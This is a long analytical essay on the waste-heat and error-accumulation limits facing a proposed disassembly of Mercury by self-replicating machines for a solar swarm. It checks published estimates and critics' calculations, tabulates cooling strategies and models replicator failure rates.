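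The 1,000 kelvin row is therefore already optimistic. Known methods might let some machinery run with outer surfaces that hot while its chips and motors stay cooler inside. The rows below it would require an industry built almost entirely from materials that are rare on Earth and perhaps on Mercury too.

### How little heat the timetable allows

The published schedule, which removes about 98% of Mercury in the last four years, also implies a limit on waste heat. Spread over those years, the binding energy comes to about 1.4 × 10²² watts of useful lifting power. A surface at 1,000 kelvin can shed 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts, so waste heat can be no more than 0.03% of the lifting power. The limit rises to about 0.5% at 2,000 kelvin and about 2.4% at 3,000 kelvin.

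For comparison, large power transformers, among the most efficient machines in use, lose a few tenths of a percent. But they have no moving parts and only change one voltage into another, while a launcher has to switch enormous currents on and off as each payload passes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the launcher's efficiency without measurements. For a different launcher, which would send probes to other galaxies, they cite calculations that coilguns with superconducting coils could in theory approach 100% efficiency, then assume at least 50% because practical machines always fall short of theory. Known superconductors also work only far below the temperature of Mercury's ground, and the refrigerators to keep them cold would add more heat.

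If power arrives as a beam, the receivers also produce heat, and thequantummilkman suspects that they would be the hottest equipment on the planet. Bradbury guessed that solar cells tuned to a single colour of laser light would convert at least 70% of the beam and perhaps 90%. Suppose that the launchers are 99% efficient but the receivers lose between 10% and 30% of the beam, all of it as heat on the ground. At 1,000 kelvin, the receiver losses raise the time to lift the planet from 140 years to between 1,600 and 6,000, so a nearly perfect launcher helps little unless the receivers also lose very little.

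Digging, crushing and refining also produce heat. Removing Mercury in a century means lifting about 10¹⁴ kilograms a second. With the surface at 1,000 kelvin, all the machines that handle a kilogram can together leave behind only 41 kilojoules of heat. That would warm a kilogram of rock by about 40 degrees. It is roughly the energy miners on Earth use just to grind a kilogram of hard ore, and a fortieth of what it takes to melt it. The paper allows 81 megajoules per kilogram for everything other than lifting, which is 2,000 times the 41-kilojoule limit.

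A project that removes the whole planet in a century could not refine the rock on the ground unless it recovered nearly all the waste heat or found another way to get rid of it. Otherwise, it would have to launch the raw material almost untreated, including the waste rock.

### Two versions of the objection

In 2019, Richard Korzekwa estimated how hot Mercury's surface would have to get, in a list of points in the paper that seemed doubtful to him. He assumed that the power near the end would exceed 10²⁴ watts and that the disassembly would be 90% efficient. He wrote that the surface would then have to reach about 7,000 kelvin to radiate the remaining 10% as heat, which is hotter than the Sun's surface and more than twice the boiling point of iron or silica.

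His inputs appear to give a temperature higher than 7,000 kelvin. A tenth of 10²⁴ watts is 10²³ watts of heat, or 1.3 × 10⁹ watts per square metre of Mercury's surface, and the surface would have to be at about 12,000 kelvin to radiate that much. At 7,000 kelvin it would shed only 10²² watts, so he may have dropped a factor of ten. Correcting the error would strengthen his objection.

Korzekwa then listed three ways to keep the surface below the boiling point of silica: a process more than 99.98% efficient, a heat sink many times the size of Jupiter, or a power limit of about 10²⁰ watts. To avoid melting the planet, the limit would have to be about 10¹⁹ watts. The efficiency figure is correct for a power of 10²⁴ watts and a surface at about 2,600 kelvin. The two power limits are correct if all the power becomes heat, since 10²⁰ watts would heat the surface to 2,200 kelvin and 10¹⁹ watts would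 heat it to 1,240 kelvin. If the process were 90% efficient, the builders could use ten times as much power for the same surface temperature.

He thought this would make the work take "a few orders of magnitude longer" without ruining the paper's argument. On his 90% assumption, his two limits give about 630 and 6,300 years. If the limits apply to the heat alone, the times fall to 63 and 630 years. Across these cases, the delay is a factor of between 2 and 200, so "a few orders of magnitude" is near the pessimistic end.

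thequantummilkman works through the same limit in more detail. The essay starts with the extreme case, in which the Sun's entire output becomes heat on Mercury, and finds a surface temperature of 97,000 kelvin. That figure is correct. Smaller amounts of power lower it only slowly, because the temperature follows the fourth root of the power. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would still mean 9,700 kelvin.

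The essay then assumes that lifting is 50% efficient, which thequantummilkman calls more generous than the paper. It concludes that the work would reach its maximum heat about two decades in and take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. The table's 50% column is consistent with this, with times from 53 years at 4,000 kelvin to 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. The rebuilt model is too, if the paper's nine tenths all become heat on the planet. Power then reaches the limit in about year 23 for a surface at 1,000 kelvin and year 29 for one at 4,000 kelvin. By year 23, less than a hundred-thousandth of Mercury has been removed.

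From then on, heat limits the project's pace. The swarm keeps growing as launches continue, but by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

### Whether sunlight can be concentrated on Mercury at all

In an online discussion of the paper, another critic argued that the scheme has a more basic flaw because it breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Under that law, heat can't flow from a colder body to a hotter one unless work is done to move it, so no arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. By his calculation, this limits the power that could be focused on Mercury to about 10¹⁵ watts, a billionth of what the paper uses.

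The rule holds for mirrors and lenses. A mirror can make the Sun appear in another part of the sky, but it can't make the Sun look brighter. At most, mirrors could fill Mercury's whole sky with images of the Sun. Each square metre of the planet would then receive about 63 million watts, as much as a square metre of the Sun emits, and Mercury would heat up until it was as hot as the Sun's surface and radiated as much as it received. If mirrors could heat it further, an engine running between the hot planet and the cooler Sun would produce work from nothing.

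But the limit is much higher than he claimed. It equals the Sun's output divided by the square of the ratio between the two radii. He took the ratio to be half a million, when the Sun's radius is only 285 times Mercury's:

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 285² ≈ 5 × 10²¹ watts

The paper's peak of 10²⁴ watts is therefore about 200 times the limit for mirrors, rather than a billion times. Mirrors alone could still deliver a thousand times the power that a surface at 1,000 kelvin can shed.

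Sandberg replied that the plan does not rely on mirrors to deliver the power. As he remembered it, solar cells would turn sunlight into electricity, and the power would travel to Mercury as microwaves, which receivers there would turn back into electricity. The preprint does mention mirrors, which probably misled the critic, but those mirrors would shine on the engines in orbit, not on Mercury.

The critic still argued that the second law covers every method, because any device that collected heat from a large body and used it to make a small one hotter would allow free energy. His argument leaves out the waste heat at the collectors. On the paper's assumptions, a collector sends one watt to Mercury for every three watts of sunlight it catches and radiates the other two into cold space as heat. The second law concerns entropy, which for a flow of heat is proportional to energy divided by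 temperature. Sunlight has a temperature of about 5,800 kelvin and a collector might be at 600, so the two watts of waste heat carry away about six times as much entropy as the three watts of sunlight brought in. Total entropy therefore rises, as the law requires. An engine on Mercury could recover at most the one watt of work that the beam delivered, so the method would not provide free energy.

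A cheap laser pointer powered by a solar cell is a counterexample to the general claim. If its five-milliwatt beam is focused on a spot three thousandths of a millimetre wide, the spot receives over ten times as much power per square metre as the Sun's surface emits. This is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics because nearly all the sunlight that falls on the cell becomes heat.

The limit does apply to one alternative that thequantummilkman considers, which is to skip the receivers and boil Mercury away by aiming sunlight at it with a mirror. Mirrors can't heat anything beyond the Sun's 5,800 kelvin, so they can't reach the 97,000 kelvin that the essay uses. At 5,800 kelvin, an average iron atom moves at about 1.5 kilometres per second, well below the 4.3 kilometres per second it needs to escape.

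The critic also asked what would stop the equipment on Mercury from melting, which was a stronger objection. He suggested that the equipment would have to convert the power with an efficiency of 99.999999999%. With 10²⁴ watts arriving and a surface at 1,000 kelvin, the correct figure is about 99.9996%, which is still well beyond any machine that handles rock. He also estimated that the radiators would need more than a billion times Mercury's surface area. If all the power became heat, radiators at 1,000 kelvin would need about 240,000 times the planet's area, or about 24,000 times at 90% efficiency.

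Sandberg accepted that waste heat is "by no means trivial" and might slow down mining that is too concentrated in one place, which he saw as another reason to prefer the asteroid belt. He was more worried about how to decide which machines to build at each stage. But with a surface at 1,000 kelvin, launchers that lose half their energy, and no way to move heat off Mercury, removing the whole planet would take about 700 times the 31 years.

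## Moving heat off the planet and cooling the factories

Launchers that waste half their energy leave 9 megajoules of heat on Mercury for every kilogram they send up. To take the planet apart in less than 22,000 years without letting the ground get hotter than 1,000 kelvin, builders would have to release less heat there per kilogram or radiate it from a larger area. thequantummilkman lists ways of doing both but works out numbers for only some of them. (Every calculation below without a named source is own arithmetic.)

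### Refining in orbit

Processing could be the largest source of heat. If factories in orbit did all the processing, the heat left on the planet would fall from as much as the 81 megajoules per kilogram in Armstrong and Sandberg's budget to 9 if the launchers wasted half their energy, or to 1 if they wasted a tenth.

The drawback is that the launchers have to lift the waste rock too. That doesn't matter if the goal is to remove the whole planet, but it matters a great deal for a light swarm. Suppose the collectors are aluminium films that weigh 10 grams per square metre. Melting the 14 kilograms of rock needed for each kilogram of aluminium releases 23 megajoules of heat on the ground. If the smelters also waste as much energy as the chemistry needs, they add 29 megajoules, and launching the finished metal at 50% efficiency adds 9. At 61 megajoules per kilogram, the material for a complete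 swarm takes 190 years to leave, compared with 28 years if the launchers were the only source of heat.

Launching the raw rock instead would take longer with the same launchers. Launching 14 kilograms of rock releases 126 megajoules of heat, at 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the job takes 400 years. Refining aluminium in orbit shortens the job only if the launchers are more than about 70% efficient. At 90% efficiency, the job takes 44 years. Machines could reduce the mass to be launched by picking out aluminium-rich grains first, although grinding the rock to free them also releases heat.

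### Radiators on orbital rings

An orbital ring is a band of material that circles a planet faster than a satellite would at the same height. The extra speed makes the band pull outward, so platforms that float on it magnetically can stay still above the ground. A band moving at twice the orbital speed can hold up about three times its own mass. thequantummilkman suggests using such rings to support a network of heat exchangers, but leaves open how much energy keeping them stable would take. Nobody has built an orbital ring.

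Orion's Arm's *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, a page from a science-fiction worldbuilding project, describes a shell on such rings that collects the material and radiates the heat. The radiators must grow as the planet shrinks, because the core adds heat. The page estimates that disassembling Mercury would take about thirty days. At that pace, even with 99% launch efficiency, a shell at 1,000 kelvin would need a radius of about 100,000 kilometres to radiate the waste heat.

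Taking a century to disassemble Mercury would make cooling easier. At 50% efficiency, the project would have to shed an average of 5.7 × 10²⁰ watts of heat. Radiators at 1,000 kelvin would need 134 times Mercury's surface area, equivalent to a spherical shell with a radius of 28,000 kilometres. At 5 kilograms per square metre, the shell would have less than a millionth of the planet's mass.

Getting the heat up to the shell is much harder. A shell that only absorbs the ground's thermal radiation doesn't help, because the ground still can't radiate more than before, and the shell sends part of the heat back. Builders would have to pump the heat up in a fluid. A kilogram of liquid sodium that warms by 300 kelvin carries 0.38 megajoules, so each kilogram of cargo, with its 9 megajoules of waste heat, would need about 24 kilograms of sodium. Raising a kilogram of sodium to the shell takes 8.2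 megajoules, over twenty times the heat it carries. Turbines could recover most of that energy from the sodium on its way down, but large pumps and turbines each lose around 10% of the energy they handle, and a combined loss of more than about 5% would heat the sodium more than the machines on the ground had.

It would be better to put the hot machines on the rings, so that most of the heat would be released next to the radiators. Receivers on the rings could turn the beam into electricity, and motors could haul rock up by cable, since, as thequantummilkman points out, rings allow travel to space without high launch speeds. The shell would need gaps to let the ground cool, so it would have to be larger to compensate.

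### Storing heat in the planet

Mercury itself could absorb some of the launchers' waste heat. Warming the whole planet by 1,000 kelvin would take 1.6 × 10²⁹ joules, based on thequantummilkman's figure of 500 joules per kilogram per kelvin, which is low for hot rock but reasonable for a planet made mostly of iron. That is 9% of the binding energy, enough to absorb all the waste heat of launchers that are 92% efficient. But much of the interior is already hotter than 1,000 kelvin, so the planet can absorb far less than this before reaching its melting point.

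Rock also conducts heat very slowly. At the diffusivity thequantummilkman gives, 2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, heat spreads about 25 metres into the ground in ten years and 80 metres in a hundred. If the surface went from 400 to 1,000 kelvin and stayed there for a century, the ground would absorb an average of about 50 watts per square metre, while the surface would radiate 57,000.

Wells could carry the heat deeper, but they would have to be about 15 metres apart to warm the rock between them within a year. If builders drilled these wells 100 kilometres deep all over the planet and warmed the rock by 600 kelvin, the rock would hold about nine months' worth of the heat from a century-long project. The diggers would then have to work in the hot rock.

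### Heat pumps and hot cargo

A refrigerator moves heat from machinery to a hotter radiator, which sheds far more heat per square metre. An ideal heat pump between machines at 1,000 kelvin and a radiator at 2,000 uses one joule of work for every joule it removes. The radiator has to shed both, but it sheds 16 times as much per square metre as one at 1,000 kelvin, so each square metre removes eight times as much heat from the machines. If the pump needs twice the ideal work, the gain is about fivefold. thequantummilkman imagines tungsten barges that float on lava, with nested refrigerators that use molten iron as the working fluid. He or she is pessimistic about the idea, because the hot side of the refrigerator can melt like any other machine and each added layer lowers the efficiency.

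The cargo can also carry heat away. At 90% efficiency, the launcher wastes 1 megajoule per kilogram of cargo, about what rock absorbs when it warms by 1,000 kelvin. Blocks that leave at 1,300 kelvin instead of 300 could therefore carry off all of the launcher's waste heat and cool in space.

This works only if the builders can get the heat into the rock. Coils and electronics have to stay much cooler than 1,300 kelvin. If they run at 600 kelvin, their heat flows into the rock unaided only until the rock reaches 600 too. An ideal heat pump could move the rest with 0.24 megajoules of work per kilogram of rock. That work also ends up in the rock as heat, which leaves room for 0.76 megajoules from the machines. If the pump needs twice as much work, the rock can take only about half a megajoule per kilogram from the machines, and the launchers have to be 95% efficient.

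The launcher can probably withstand the hot cargo. Accelerated at a hundred times Earth's gravity, a block reaches escape velocity in 4.4 seconds, on a track 9 kilometres long. In that time a one-tonne cube at 1,300 kelvin radiates only 0.2% of the heat it carries. Iron is no longer magnetic at that temperature, so the coils would have to push a cooler sled, which would then have to return. The rock might also need a mould to keep it from crumbling or sagging.

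Hot cargo helps much less if the other losses are large. With launchers at 50%, it carries away 1 of the 9 megajoules and shortens the removal of the planet from 22,000 years to about 16,000. With launchers at 90% and receivers that lose a tenth of the beam, the total loss is 2.1 megajoules, and the time falls from 5,200 years to about 1,200. The gain there is more than twofold because the heat from launching each kilogram falls as the planet shrinks, while the cargo can still carry a full megajoule. (Both results assume that the pumps need hardly any work.)

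### Catching the cargo from above

thequantummilkman's "sky scoop" does most of the lifting from orbit. A device on the ground throws rock a few hundred metres up. A much heavier cup-shaped satellite, on an orbit that passes close to the surface at nearly escape velocity, closes around the rock and carries it off. Another spacecraft later restores the speed that the scoop has lost.

Throwing a kilogram of rock 500 metres up on Mercury takes 1.85 kilojoules, about a five-thousandth of the energy it needs to escape. A heavy scoop that catches the rock loses 18 megajoules of kinetic energy per kilogram. Half of this goes into the rock's motion and half becomes heat in the scoop, which explains thequantummilkman's rough figure of 50% efficiency. Nearly all the heat left on the planet therefore comes from digging and crushing. If the machines grind all the rock finely, at about 40 kilojoules per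 kilogram, Mercury can be gone in about 300 years. If they break it into blocks with a tenth of that energy, the limit is closer to 40 years.

Nobody has tested such a catch. Each kilogram arrives with 9 megajoules of energy, as much as two kilograms of TNT and more than five times what it takes to melt it. An iron scoop with twenty times the mass of its catch would warm by about 650 kelvin on each pass. thequantummilkman asks how large a scoop must be to survive and how soon it could return. If each scoop returned once a day, removing Mercury in a century would take scoops totaling 1.8 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or about 0.05% of the planet's mass. Steering them through orbital traffic is a separate problem.

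thequantummilkman also asks whether the scoops would heat the planet from above. A scoop that radiates equally in all directions from ten Mercury radii away sends only 0.25% of its heat back. But for a century-long removal, even that would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ watts, a third of what the surface can shed at 1,000 kelvin. The scoops would have to hold most of their heat until they were farther out.

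### Spinning, smashing and blasting

Some of thequantummilkman's other ideas face problems sooner. One is to spin the planet apart with the pressure of sunlight. If the Sun's whole output pushed on one edge, the equator would reach escape velocity in 11 years, but the mirrors on the surface could absorb no more than one part in 90 million of that light without heating the ground above 1,000 kelvin.

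Another option is to smash Ceres, the largest asteroid, into Mercury. The impact would release energy equal to only about 7% of the planet's binding energy. If most of that became heat, Mercury's surface would take about fifty years to radiate it away at 2,000 kelvin.

The one advantage of antimatter charges is that no machines need to stay on the ground, so the surface could stay molten between blasts and radiate heat quickly. But even if all their energy went into lifting material, the charges would have to contain 10 billion tonnes of antimatter. If half the energy heated the ground instead, and the ground averaged 2,000 kelvin, disassembly would still take about 1,400 years.

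### Moving to smaller bodies

thequantummilkman suggests sending the fleet to the asteroid belt once Mercury can't take any more power. A body's surface area grows with the square of its radius, but its binding energy grows with the fifth power, so small bodies can shed the heat from their own disassembly much faster. Lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes 0.13 megajoules. On an asteroid 100 kilometres across it takes 1.7 kilojoules, less than raising the same kilogram 500 metres on Mercury, so the heat of lifting hardly matters there.

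The asteroid belt can't replace Mercury in a plan that needs the mass of a planet. thequantummilkman gives the belt's mass as 2.39 × 10²¹ kilograms, which is 0.7% of Mercury's. That is nearly six times the mass of a complete swarm at 10 grams per square metre, but stony meteorites contain only about 1% aluminium. If the belt has the same composition, its aluminium would cover the sphere at Mercury's distance with only about half a gram per square metre. An iron swarm at 10 grams per square metre would be just possible, but it would take nearly all the iron in the belt.

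Sunlight in the middle of the asteroid belt is also only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury (thequantummilkman rounds this to a hundredth), so the existing swarm would have to beam energy out to the asteroids. Finished collectors could sail inward on light pressure, as thequantummilkman suggests. A reflector that weighs 10 grams per square metre would take about four years to make the trip, nearly doubling a five-year processing lag.

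### Cooling a factory in space

If factories in orbit do the refining, they need radiators of their own. A factory that processes its own mass in a time τ, and releases an energy e for each kilogram processed, gives off e/τ watts per kilogram of its mass. A flat panel at temperature T sheds 2σT⁴ watts per square metre, because both faces radiate. If the panel has an areal density d, then

radiator mass ÷ factory mass = (e ÷ τ) × d ÷ (2σT⁴)

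If processing releases 50 megajoules of heat per kilogram of material, a factory that processes its own mass in a month gives off 19 watts per kilogram of factory. A radiator panel that runs at 400 kelvin and weighs 5 kilograms per square metre sheds 2,900 watts per square metre from its two faces combined, or 580 watts per kilogram of panel. The radiators therefore add about 3% to the factory's mass. If the factory processes its own mass in a day, the radiators weigh as much as the factory.

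The factory also has to build its radiators. A kilogram of radiator takes a day to shed the heat from making one kilogram of anything, so radiators add a day to the time a complete system takes to copy itself, however fast the rest works. With Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 81 megajoules, radiators would add about 1.6 days.

Existing radiators perform much worse. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts those on the International Space Station at about 13 watts per kilogram. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite panels imply about 90, and Forethought projects 170 to 360 for designs that nobody has flown at scale.

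| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Radiator mass, relative to a factory that processes its own mass in a month | The same for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | 13 | 1.5 times | 45 times |
| Carbon composite, ground tests | about 90 | 21% | 6.4 times |
| Forethought's estimate for simple panels | 175 | 11% | 3.3 times |
| 5 kg/m² at 400 K | 580 | 3% | equal |

Much of the difference comes from temperature. According to Forethought, ammonia leaves the Space Station's radiators at about −40 °C, while the panels that shed 175 watts per kilogram would run at 20 to 40 °C. At 127 °C (400 kelvin), the same panels would shed about 530 watts per kilogram, so the 580 in the last row is ambitious but roughly consistent with the projection.

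Chips need cooler radiators than furnaces do, because the practical limit for their coolant is 40 to 60 °C, according to Forethought. It judges that pumping their heat up to a hotter radiator isn't worth the trouble. Furnaces can use hotter radiators, and a radiator at 600 kelvin sheds five times as much heat as one of the same size at 400 kelvin. A factory could therefore use small, hot panels for its furnaces and larger, cooler ones for its electronics.

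Near Mercury, the panels should also stand edge-on to the Sun. Sunlight there delivers about three times as much power per square metre as the 400-kelvin panel sheds from both faces together. Even a white panel that reflects 90% of the sunlight would lose almost a third of its cooling capacity if it faced the Sun, and a black panel tilted 19 degrees from edge-on would provide no cooling.

Mercury itself is a second source of heat, after the Sun. BepiColombo, the mission now close to the planet, has to deal with both. ESA says the orbiter's radiator must always face deep space, so the orbiter will turn around once every Mercury year to keep the Sun off it. Titanium fins, angled like the slats of a blind, let the spacecraft's heat out and reflect the planet's infrared away. The problem would be much worse with the whole surface at 1,000 kelvin. A 400-kelvin panel facing the planet would have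 to be about 20 Mercury radii away, or nearly 50,000 kilometres, for the planet's heat to take up less than 5% of its capacity.

There is plenty of room for radiators farther from the planet. Processing all of Mercury in a century at 50 megajoules per kilogram would release 5 × 10²¹ watts of heat. The radiators would need 24,000 times the planet's surface area, but if they shed 580 watts per kilogram, their mass would be only 0.003% of Mercury's. Even at the Space Station's 13 watts per kilogram, it would be about 0.1%.

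### Which escapes gain a factor of ten

The next table shows how long each job would take if the planet's heat limit were the only constraint, with the ground at 1,000 kelvin. The swarm is the complete aluminium swarm, at 10 grams per square metre. Refining happens in orbit in every row except the first. Receiver losses are included only where noted.

| Method | Whole planet | Aluminium swarm |
|---|---|---|
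| Refining on the ground, launchers at 50% | over 100,000 years | 190 years |
| Raw rock, launchers at 50% | 22,000 years | 400 years |
| Raw rock, launchers at 90%, receivers that lose 10% | 5,200 years | 93 years |
| The same, with cargo at 1,300 K | 1,200 years | 49 years |
| Receivers and lifts on rings, 50% efficient | 100 to 300 years | 3 years |
| Scoops, rock ground finely | 300 years | 2 years |

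Rings and scoops ease the limit by a factor of seventy or more for the whole planet without unusually efficient machines, but they have had the least engineering work of any of the methods. Hot cargo gains a factor of ten only if the other losses are already close to 1 megajoule per kilogram. Orbital refining can also gain a factor of ten for a whole planet, but for an aluminium swarm it gains nothing without good launchers. Pumping coolant up to a distant shell, or pushing heat into the ground, mostly moves the heat somewhere it is just as hard to remove.

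## Errors, wear and failure over many generations of machines

Every way of cooling Mercury depends on pumps, launchers or scoops that keep working, and Armstrong and Sandberg's model assumes that all the machines do. Critics of self-replicating machines argue that small faults would build up over generations of copying until the copies stopped working.

How much error could build up depends on the number of generations. A seed of about 4,200 tonnes must grow 10¹⁴-fold to match the mass of a complete 10-gram swarm, which takes 47 doublings (own arithmetic, as are all calculations below unless a source is named). If each machine builds one copy per doubling and keeps working, the average machine at the end is only about 24 copying steps from the seed, because half the machines after each doubling are older ones. Machines that make more copies at a time need fewer generations. *To Evolve or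 Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben) describes a lunar machine that makes two copies per generation. The stock then triples each time, and 30 generations are enough.

"Error accumulation" can mean copying errors in the machines' instructions, a loss of precision in the tools that make tools, or machines breaking and wearing out. People often use evidence about one of these problems to argue about another. In the comments on Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Networks Among the Stars* (2012), one reader argues that physical errors in duplicated chips and mechanical parts make mutations inevitable. Another replies that manufacturing variation doesn't matter, because the next generation doesn't inherit it. That is true of a scratch on a casing, but a crooked guide rail in a lathe can make the next lathe crooked too.

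### Copying errors in the instructions

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that natural selection can preserve only a limited amount of information if copying is inaccurate. Suppose that a message has L symbols and that each symbol has a chance R of changing in a copy. The share of perfect copies is then e^(−RL). If the original version reproduces s times as fast as its altered copies, it survives only if

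s × e^(−RL) > 1, or L < ln(s) ÷ R

Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, altered copies swamp the original and the information is lost.

Machines that copied their instructions inaccurately would be far past the threshold. Ellery and Eiben give one wrong bit in a million as a typical error rate in spacecraft communications. At that rate, each copy of instructions 10¹³ bits long, a little over a terabyte, would contain about ten million errors. Even at one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, which they call desirable, about one copy in a hundred would contain an error.

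Error-correcting codes reduce the error rate much further by adding redundant bits. The simplest code stores each bit several times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit is independently wrong with probability 10⁻⁶, the probability that at least two of three copies are wrong is only 3 × 10⁻¹². The probability of a wrong majority falls to 10⁻¹⁷ with five copies and 5 × 10⁻³⁴ with eleven. Building 10¹⁴ machines means copying 10²⁷ bits, so with eleven copies the chance of even one wrong bit after voting in the entire project is less than one in a million. Ellery and Eiben state the general rule that the effort rises linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

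Practical codes do this with less storage. The Reed-Solomon code in one spacecraft standard adds 32 symbols to every 223, or 14% more data, and can repair any 16 damaged symbols among the resulting 255. A comment in the forum thread *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* claims that if a code doubles the length of a message, more than half of the encoded message must be corrupt before the original is lost. This is true if the locations of the damaged pieces are known. Otherwise, a Reed-Solomon code of that length can repair about a quarter of the pieces.

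Machines can also check their instructions against a master copy, so that even in generation 47 the instructions are one copying step from the original. A computer can reduce any file to a 256-bit fingerprint, and a random change to the file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving the fingerprint the same. A machine whose instructions don't match the master's fingerprint would fetch a fresh copy or refuse to start. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, credits the physicist Frank Tipler with the idea of building in such restrictions, so that any altered offspring would never function.

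Wiley supports the case with the example of computer memory, which recharges every bit many times a second with almost no undetected errors. He adds that a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, a hundred times the number of machines considered here, and that many people never get cancer. The memory comparison is better evidence, because many people do get cancer.

The master copy also needs backups, but not many. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that something can have a chance of surviving forever even if the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of time, as long as the copies fail independently. A century-long project would need far fewer copies.

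Ellery and Eiben nevertheless conclude that a growing population of replicators will inevitably diverge. They want to keep machines from ever evolving out of control, and they accept that error-correcting codes can delay errors, which is enough for a project with a fixed end. Their machines also have unusually bulky memory, because each bit takes one small magnetic ring. At a tenth of a milligram per ring, 10¹³ bits would weigh 1,000 tonnes, ten times the mass of NASA's lunar seed. Error correction therefore adds little mass only if the factories have chips or can receive their instructions by radio from a shared library.

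### Tools that make tools

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes could deteriorate until they stopped reproducing, even if their software never changed. The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes, and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1963 that errors in this process could lead to more errors. In later models, if ribosomes are less accurate than a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Above that level, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilises.

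Kowald thinks that machines for cutting, welding and weighing face the same danger, and he illustrates it with a toy model. After n generations, the remaining level of function S and the time T needed to build the next generation are

S = qⁿ and T = k ÷ (S − S_d)

The variable q is the share of function that each generation passes on, S_d is the level of function at which replication stops, and k sets the overall pace. If each generation loses 5% of its function, replication stops at 10%, and the initial replication time is 500 years, then 40 generations take about six times as long to build as they would without errors, and replication stops after 45 generations.

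With a 5% loss per generation, the machines would last for just under the 47 doublings that the Mercury project needs, if every doubling counts as a generation. The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement. With a 1% loss, the machines would last for 229 generations, and the first 47 would take only about a third longer than with perfect copying.

The toy model also leaves out the outcome that keeps cells alive. Because q is always below 1, the losses multiply forever and no steady state is possible. A slightly different model allows both outcomes. Let e be the error in a tool's dimensions, a the share of that error that passes to the next tool, and b the new error added each time:

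e(next) = a × e + b

Each generation of machines multiplies the previous generation's error by a factor a and adds a new error b. If a is less than 1, the total error levels off at b ÷ (1 − a). When b is one micrometre and a is 0.5, the error never exceeds two micrometres. With the same b, the error after 47 generations is 47 micrometres if a is 1, and almost a millimetre if a is 1.1. Whether Mercury's machines deteriorate therefore depends on how much of each tool's error carries over to the tools it makes.

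Workshops keep errors low by measuring new tools against physical standards that don't descend from the old tools. Two metal plates can fit together perfectly when one is hollow and the other domed, but three plates can fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. A machinist can therefore start with three rough plates, grind down the high spots wherever a pair doesn't fit, and end up with flat surfaces without a flat reference to copy. For length, an interferometer counts wavelengths of laser light, which are the same on Mercury as on Earth. The angles round a full circle always add up to 360 degrees, so comparing the divisions of a dial with one another reveals its errors. The melting points of pure metals provide fixed reference temperatures.

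With checks like these, a tool in generation 47 can be as accurate as one in generation 1. Today's machine tools descend from far cruder ones, so accuracy does not have to decline with each generation.

The instruments add to the list of parts a factory has to make, and they need stable temperatures. A one-metre steel bar grows by about 12 micrometres per kelvin, so it would lengthen by 7 millimetres over the roughly 600 kelvin between Mercury's night and its hottest day. Machining to a micrometre over that length requires a workshop whose temperature stays within a tenth of a kelvin. The project's own waste heat may have warmed the ground under that workshop to 1,000 kelvin.

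Kowald grants that quality control could prevent the catastrophe, but he argues that mortal builders wouldn't bother with it because they want results soon and care less about what probes find at ever more distant stars. Looser tolerances mean fewer rejected parts and simpler machines, so the fastest design would be one that eventually fails. Mercury's builders would have more reason to control quality, since they need all 47 doublings and might live to see the result. Their machines also share a planet, so inspectors can compare them, scrap the bad ones and send replacements from a central workshop, which isn't possible for a lone probe at another star. If inspection made every doubling take 10% longer, the growth phase would take 10% longer.

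The quality of a material is harder to check than its length. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) names the ageing of materials as one of the two main limits on replicators, along with the difficulty of making everything from local material. The essay is about which materials could survive 10,000 years between the stars. Machines on Mercury don't have to last that long, but an alloy with a hidden impurity can pass every measurement of its shape and still crack after a few years.

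### Machines that fail at random

Rejecting machines that fail inspection keeps standards up but slows growth. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) points out that living things tolerate a great deal of error because they discard most of their offspring. It argues that engineers can't copy this strategy because their probes must build things to set tolerances within decades. But a factory can discard products without relaxing its tolerances if it makes enough of them.

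Suppose that each machine builds two successors and then wears out, and that a fraction p of the successors never work. The stock then grows by a factor of 2(1 − p) per generation, and growth by a total factor G takes

n = ln(G) ÷ ln(2(1 − p)) generations

If each machine instead builds one copy per generation and keeps working, the growth factor is 2 − p. The table shows both cases for growth by a factor of 10¹⁴.

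| Share of new machines that fail | Generations, if machines build two successors and wear out | Generations, if machines build one and keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 10% | 55 | 50 |
| 30% | 96 | 61 |
| 40% | 177 | 69 |
| 50% | never | 80 |

If each machine makes only two successors before wearing out, a 10% failure rate among them lengthens the growth phase by about 18%, a 30% rate roughly doubles it, and a 50% rate stops growth. The delay rises steeply because losing one of the two successors leaves only enough to replace the original machine. If each machine made ten successors, growth would not stop until 90% of them failed.

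Collector failures delay disassembly much less than factory failures do. In the rebuilt model, if half the collectors failed on arrival, disassembly would finish only about five years later. Poor quality could stretch the schedule to centuries only if it affected heavy machinery that copies itself slowly.

Machines that work at first wear out later. If they last L years on average, the stock loses a fraction w = 1/L each year. With M for the mass of working machinery and g for the growth rate without losses,

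dM/dt = (g × (1 − p) − w) × M

Machinery that would double every year without losses takes 14 months to double if machines last ten years, so 47 doublings take 55 years. They take 66 years if machines last five years, and 169 years if machines last two. If the average life is under 17 months, the stock shrinks. A short life does less harm when growth is faster. Wear would reduce the growth rate of Binder's deliberately short-lived equipment by only about 6%, because his solar power system doubles every 16 days.

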